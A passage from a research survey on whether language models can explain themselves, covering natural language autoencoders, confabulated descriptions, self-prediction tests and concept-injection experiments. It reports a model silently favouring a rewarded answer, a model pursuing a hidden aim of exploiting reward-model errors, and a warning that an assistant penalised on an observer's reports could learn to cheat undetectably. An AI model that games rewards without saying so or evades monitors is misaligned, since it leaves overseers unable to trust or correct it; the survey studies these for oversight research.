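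Editing a description can also change a model's behaviour. In one experiment, the user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Opus usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence than inserting the desired answer would be, because the edit mentions neither "odd" nor any particular number. A similar edit to the planned rhyme of a poem worked only about half the time.

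The descriptions also helped an AI investigator with no access to the training data discover the aim of a model that exploited reward-model errors. Introspection adapters revealed many habits of a similar model but not that aim. But what the descriptions revealed depended on the layer they came from. Those from a later layer named some of the habits but not the reward model.

The results from CHIVE are less favourable. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor these descriptions and asked it which edits to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. It did no better than a predictor that read only the conversation. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but when the edit did change the behaviour, they explicitly connected the two in only 0.6 per cent of cases. A description of what a model represents at one moment can therefore suggest a cause of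 its behaviour without showing that the cause is real.

### Invented details

The descriptions often make false claims about the text the model has read. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage does not mention. The descriptions get broad themes right more often than names and quotations, and claims that recur over several neighbouring words are more likely to be true.

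The objective helps explain why such errors persist. It rewards the description as a whole, and a false detail can carry true information. For example, the name of the wrong Korean chronicle still indicates to the reconstructor that the passage concerns Korean history. Consistent with this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false but relevant claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated claims, but less than deleting true ones.

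Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, change the training objective. Suppose one description fits activations of exactly −1 or +1, and another fits a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The best single guess is 0 for both, with the same average squared error, so the original objective cannot distinguish them. Flow-NLA instead models the distribution of activations that fit a description, and rewards the verbaliser when the actual activation is likely under that distribution. In three families of open models, this kept the benefits of the original training while slowing the growth of invented claims. In Anthropic's models, the rate of false claims had stayed roughly constant during training, so the size of the problem seems to vary between models.

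Another risk is that the two copies develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. These changes would have broken a code that relied on exact wording or order.

Copying is harder to rule out. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a variant that receives activations from 12 consecutive positions in a text. Its descriptions reproduced an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the original, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given the last 12 tokens instead of a description scored 0.64, while the full variant scored about 0.8. So a description could score fairly high without explaining what the model did with the text. The variant performed no worse than the standard version on most other tests,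 and its developers do not consider the copying a major problem so far.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects to using reconstruction as the criterion for an explanation. The objection seems logically right, because a text can pick out an activation without explaining its role, just as a fingerprint can identify a person without explaining anything they did. The experiments with edited descriptions partly answer this objection, but only for the activations that the researchers edited.

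### Does a model inherit the errors of its labels?

The main objection to all of this training is that a model can learn only what its substitute labels reward. It will learn any errors in the labels, and if the labels are correct but narrow, it may learn to pass the test in a way that has little to do with explaining itself. Christiano and colleagues' human simulator, which learns to report what a person would conclude, is an extreme case of learning errors from the labels.

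Random errors in training labels do less harm than systematic ones. Suppose a tool describes a feature correctly 80 per cent of the time and otherwise gives one of many unrelated descriptions. A model trained on enough examples will learn to give the right description the highest probability, and may then be right more often than its labels. Li and colleagues saw something like this. Their trained model's descriptions scored 45.1 for how well they predicted when a feature was active, slightly above the 43.3 scored by the labels it had learned from. Systematic errors do not cancel out. If a tool always misdescribed features related to negation, every model trained on its descriptions would learn the same mistake.

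Labels based on measured outcomes avoid much of the problem. A CHIVE label records what the model did when someone ran it, so it is valid even if the investigator's theory was poor. But the label shows only that an edit changed the behaviour. A model could predict this from general knowledge of how language models respond to prompts, without using any information about its own processing. Researchers usually investigate this possibility by comparing the model with others trained on the same data, and so far the results conflict.

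Testing a model on something its training did not involve is a good way to check that it did not merely learn the test. Hase and Potts' method, for example, looks close to a solution when judged only on the kind of cues it was trained on, but it fails on discouraging cues. Researchers can also check individual explanations with an unrelated method. In one case, Opus 4.6 used a calculator rigged to return 492 but gave the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator. A separate technique that traces the influence of features detected the same early answer and showed that it had outweighed the calculator's result.

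Neither defence will work if developers later train the model to produce reports they like better. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* recommends against using the observer's reports as a training signal for the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. If a developer penalised the assistant every time the observer reported cheating, the assistant might learn to cheat in ways the observer cannot recognise.

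## Do models know more about themselves than an observer could?

Models can know things about themselves that a well-informed observer does not, but the clearest examples are simple facts, such as the second letter of the word they would write next. The evidence conflicts on whether models know better than an observer what would change their behaviour. In the test closest to ordinary use, another model did just as well.

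The source of an explanation matters even when the explanation is correct. Suppose a model reports that it changed its answer because the user sounded confident. Language models often defer to confident users, so another model could have given the same explanation after reading the conversation. If self-explanations draw only on such general knowledge, a developer might as well ask a stronger outside model. General knowledge is also least useful when a model behaves unlike other models, which is when an auditor most needs an explanation.

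Privileged access is knowledge a model has of itself that another model could not gain from the same behavioural data. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares it to hunger, which people can feel without observing their own behaviour. The paper contrasts hunger with a model correctly reporting its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Another model can infer the temperature equally well from the prompt and the text, so the report does not require privileged access, even though it looks like introspection.

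### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, introduced the standard test. For two models, A and B, it has four steps.

1. Record how A responds to many prompts.
2. Train A to answer questions about its responses, such as "What would be the second character of your output?"
3. Train B on the same questions and answers about A.
4. Ask both models about A's responses to new kinds of prompt.

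If A does better than B, it probably used something that was not in the training examples. The researchers ran the test in both directions, so if both models showed an advantage, greater general ability could not explain it. They also prevented the models from writing any reasoning before answering.

After training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on its own behaviour, and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o's. More data would probably not have closed the first gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama barely improved after 10,000 examples.

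The models also became better at predicting how often they would give each answer, although the training gave only the most likely one. For example, if a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent, the second letter should be "a" 70 per cent of the time. On a task of this kind, self-training reduced the average error in the predicted probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while training on another model's behaviour reduced it only to 21.3.

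Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the second letter, "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character, since neither is available until the model has written a long text. It would also limit what the result means for self-explanation, because a model could correctly predict that it would write "Fuji" without having any information about why.

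### Where does the advantage appear?

Later studies applied the same idea to other kinds of question. Li and colleagues trained models to predict the output of interpretability tools, and also trained different models on the same labels. Karvonen and colleagues also trained different models on their CHIVE data, which records which prompt edits would change a model's behaviour. Mayne and colleagues did no training, but took explanations that helped observers predict a model and replaced them with explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer.

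| Study | What the models predict or explain | The model itself | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A simple property of Llama 70B's output | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Li and colleagues | Which inputs activate Llama 3.1 8B's features (0 to 100) | 76.2 | 70.3 |
| Li and colleagues | The effect of replacing one of Qwen3-8B's activations | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Li and colleagues | The effect of removing a hint from Qwen3-8B's prompt | 83.4% | 58.1% |
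| Mayne and colleagues | GPT-5 models' decisions (normalised gain) | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit would change Qwen3-8B's or Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour | No advantage | Equally good |

Mayne and colleagues' result is the most consistent but supports the weakest conclusion. Self-explanations did better than explanations from outside models in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Some of this advantage could come from the models' access to their own earlier reasoning text, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before answering, also had an advantage of 1.7 points. However, the outside explanations provided 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit of self-explanations. The outside models also had much less information than Binder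 and colleagues' observers. Each explained its own answer and had no examples of the other model's decisions to learn from. An observer given thousands of such examples might have closed the remaining gap.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) uses a more demanding comparison, testing twelve models' descriptions of their own behaviour on nine benchmarks against a baseline built from other models' behaviour. It concludes that the descriptions are generic, and finds no improvement in more capable models.

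### Why do the results conflict?

The sharpest conflict is between Li and colleagues, who found a 25-point advantage on hints, and Karvonen and colleagues, who found none on CHIVE edits. Both studies trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, so neither the choice of models nor the use of training can explain the difference.

The type of question is a more plausible explanation. Li and colleagues asked about the next token after a multiple-choice question. A hint such as "Hint: B" matters only if the model would otherwise have chosen something else, so a model that can work out its own answer has most of the information it needs to predict the hint's effect. The CHIVE questions concern features of long responses, such as whether a description of a program contains a certain mistake. If the advantage comes from self-simulation, it should disappear on these questions, as it did for film reviews.

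This does not explain why Binder and colleagues found no advantage on hints. The outside model may have predicted well there because models are generally more likely to give way to hints on questions they find difficult, and GPT-4o could learn to recognise those questions. There is no such general pattern for predicting the second letter of a word. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that the effect may be fragile and vary between pairs of models.

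They also suggest that the target may benefit from access to itself only after both models have learned its general habits. On a subject as varied as theirs, 23,944 training examples might not be enough. Li and colleagues' results on feature descriptions suggest the opposite. With 0.8 per cent of the training data, Llama had already reached 71 to 89 per cent of its final scores when describing itself, while Qwen had reached 24 to 66 per cent of its final scores, which were lower. Llama's advantage was therefore largest when data was scarce, although this may not hold for predicting behaviour.

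*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that differences between models in training data or built-in tendencies can produce an apparent self-advantage without any introspection. In Li and colleagues' study, the older Llama 3 8B described Llama 3.1 8B's features as well as Llama 3.1 8B did (77.0 against 76.2). The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9. The 70B model's activations have a different format, and its score rose to 74.1 when the researchers trained a translation between the two formats.

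For features, much of the advantage seems to come from receiving numbers in a familiar format, and a close relative of the model shares that advantage. Format cannot explain the advantage on hints, because both models read only text in that task. A close relative might also do well on hints, since it could run nearly the same computation, but none of these studies compared near-copies on that task.

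Before training, models predicted their own simple behaviour little better than always guessing the most common response would, and Qwen3-8B was almost always wrong about hints. Training therefore seems necessary for a large advantage over an observer, but Karvonen and colleagues' result shows that it is not sufficient.

### Learning to explain behaviour that nobody labelled

Training a model on explanations also changes how it behaves, so the labels, which describe the original model, gradually become out of date. A model that only imitated its labels would keep describing the original model's behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) found that models often describe their current behaviour instead.

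They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its response would change without a certain cue. The cue was a hint in a multiple-choice question, an instruction that presented a moral dilemma in the first or third person, or a description of the user's role in a request that the model might refuse. The training minimised

L = E[−log p(e | q)] + λ · D_KL(original behaviour ‖ current behaviour)

where e is the fixed label for question q. The second term discourages the model from changing its behaviour, but some change occurred anyway. The informative cases are those in which the old and new behaviour call for different explanations. When the model's explanation matched one of them, it could be right about its former self or its current self, but not both. The researchers found that it favoured the current one in 79 per cent of these cases for hints, 82 per cent for moral dilemmas and 63 per cent for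 refusals. Without the second term, behaviour changed much more and the pattern reversed.

To test how accurate the labels had to be, the researchers rewrote them at every step of training on hints. A set share of the labels matched the model's current behaviour, and the rest were random alternatives. The model described its current behaviour better than its original behaviour when at least 70 per cent of the labels matched, but it described both badly when 60 per cent or fewer did.

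The 70 per cent figure is not a general threshold. In another experiment, the researchers gave Qwen labels describing Llama 3.1 8B, and these matched Qwen's own labels in only 53 per cent of cases. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own current behaviour better than Llama's, though their accuracy fell to 69 per cent, from 88 per cent with its own labels. A test of different learning rates also gave evidence that agreement between the labels was not the only explanation.

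These results show that a model trained by imitation can learn something other than imitation. It could learn a separate fact about its earlier behaviour for each kind of question, or it could learn the single rule of working out the answer without the cue and reporting that. The rule fits most of the labels, and it stays correct when the behaviour changes. Evidence from inside the model supports this account. When Guo and colleagues replaced activations, the effects on the model's answer and on its explanation had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the second term.

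One test used nonsense questions about invented subjects. The researchers trained the model on answers to some of them, but never on explanations of those answers. The model explained its behaviour correctly on 90.5 per cent of these questions and on 79.8 per cent of new ones, where its answers without a hint were nearly random. A version not trained on the nonsense questions predicted this behaviour only at chance. An observer would have little basis for predicting these answers, because no general theory predicts arbitrary ones.

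This partly addresses the worry that a model will reproduce the errors in its labels. But each model learned about only one kind of cue, and the question always named that cue. The weaker result on refusals also suggests that the effect is harder to get when the behaviour is a longer piece of writing.

### Can a model detect a change to its activations?

A more direct approach is to ask models about their activations. In one kind of test, researchers sort a model's activations into groups, show it examples with group labels, and ask it to label new ones. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) showed that this task does not require privileged access. Simple classifiers given only the representations of the input words, before the model had processed them in context, did as well as the model or better. When the researchers replaced the labels with ones unrelated to the meaning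 of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the most common label.

Concept injection avoids this problem because the text contains no trace of the answer. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the method in 2025, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Researchers first record a model's activations for a word such as "dust" and subtract the average for many other words. This gives a direction v that represents the concept. They then add it to the activations h while the model works on something else:

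h′ = h + αv

where α is the strength of the injection. They tell the model that they may have injected a thought, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.

Some Claude models could sometimes detect the injection and name the concept. VentureBeat reports a success rate of about 20 per cent, which Lindsey attributes partly to the difficulty of a task that was not part of the models' training. Injections that were too strong made the models fixate on the concept. The researchers could check only the claim that a certain concept was present, and the models probably made up many of the other details.

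### The bias towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this on Claude Opus 4.1 with unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Small models, however, do show this bias. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it had detected an injected thought, and also asked it questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, injection raised the model's preference for "yes" by almost exactly the same amount on both kinds of question (a correlation of 0.999), so the apparent detection was entirely due to the bias.

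The researchers therefore used two tests in which a tendency to answer "yes" cannot improve the score. In sentence localisation, the model reads several numbered sentences and has to pick the one where the researchers injected a concept. They inject it into each sentence in turn, so the model cannot work out the answer from the wording alone. In strength comparison, the model has to pick the sentence with the stronger of two injections, and the researchers then swap the strengths.

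With the best layer and strength for each model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model located the sentence about 65 per cent of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model about 88 per cent, where chance was 20 per cent. The 1-billion-parameter model did no better than chance. These peak scores show that detection is possible, but not that it is reliable. In a version with ten sentences, where chance was 10 per cent, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 16.8 per cent over all settings.

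Training on localisation raised the smallest model's average accuracy from 9.6 to 60.6 per cent. Hahami and colleagues also report that the skill carried over to strength comparison, where one version of the training raised average accuracy from 30.2 to 52.2 per cent. Chance is 50 per cent, so 52.2 per cent is weak evidence of a general skill, although the trained model was always right at its best setting.

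Multiple-choice questions about the concept also avoid the bias. *Latent Introspection* (2026) offers a model nine concepts and "no injection", in random order. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tests whether models can find the location of an injection. Three models did better than chance even when the labels were shuffled, but not when the researchers injected random directions of the same size, so the models were not responding only to the size of the disturbance. Accuracy was also low when the researchers wrote the concept's name into the text instead of injecting it, which suggests the models were not responding only to the presence of an odd word.

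### What does the model detect?

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with large open models. The models could often detect that something unusual had happened, but they could not reliably identify the concept involved and tended to guess common words such as "apple".

Singh and colleagues tested whether models could tell an injection from an unusual prompt. In some trials they injected nothing, but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had seemed to detect injections, often reported one in these trials too. When they could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. The models' reports may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular.

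However, this sensitivity is not a trivial effect of the injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found moderate detection rates with no false alarms across varied prompts, and traced detection to many directions in the model's activations. The ability appeared only after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Detection improved by about 50 per cent when directions associated with refusal were suppressed, and by about 75 per cent when a trained vector was added. The vector seems mainly to have made the model report more assertively, so models without it may detect more than they report.

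Whether this counts as privileged access depends on the observer. Someone who reads only the conversation cannot know that an injection took place, so a model that detects one has information this observer lacks. An engineer who can read the activations could also detect it, using a simple rule. Singh and colleagues describe one that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Such a rule would often be right, but it would not involve any representation of the model's own states.

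A model that could name every injected concept might still be unable to explain its ordinary behaviour, because detecting a concept does not require identifying its effects. To explain why it misread the program in the CHIVE example, Gemma 3 27B would have to report that the names of the inputs caused the mistake.
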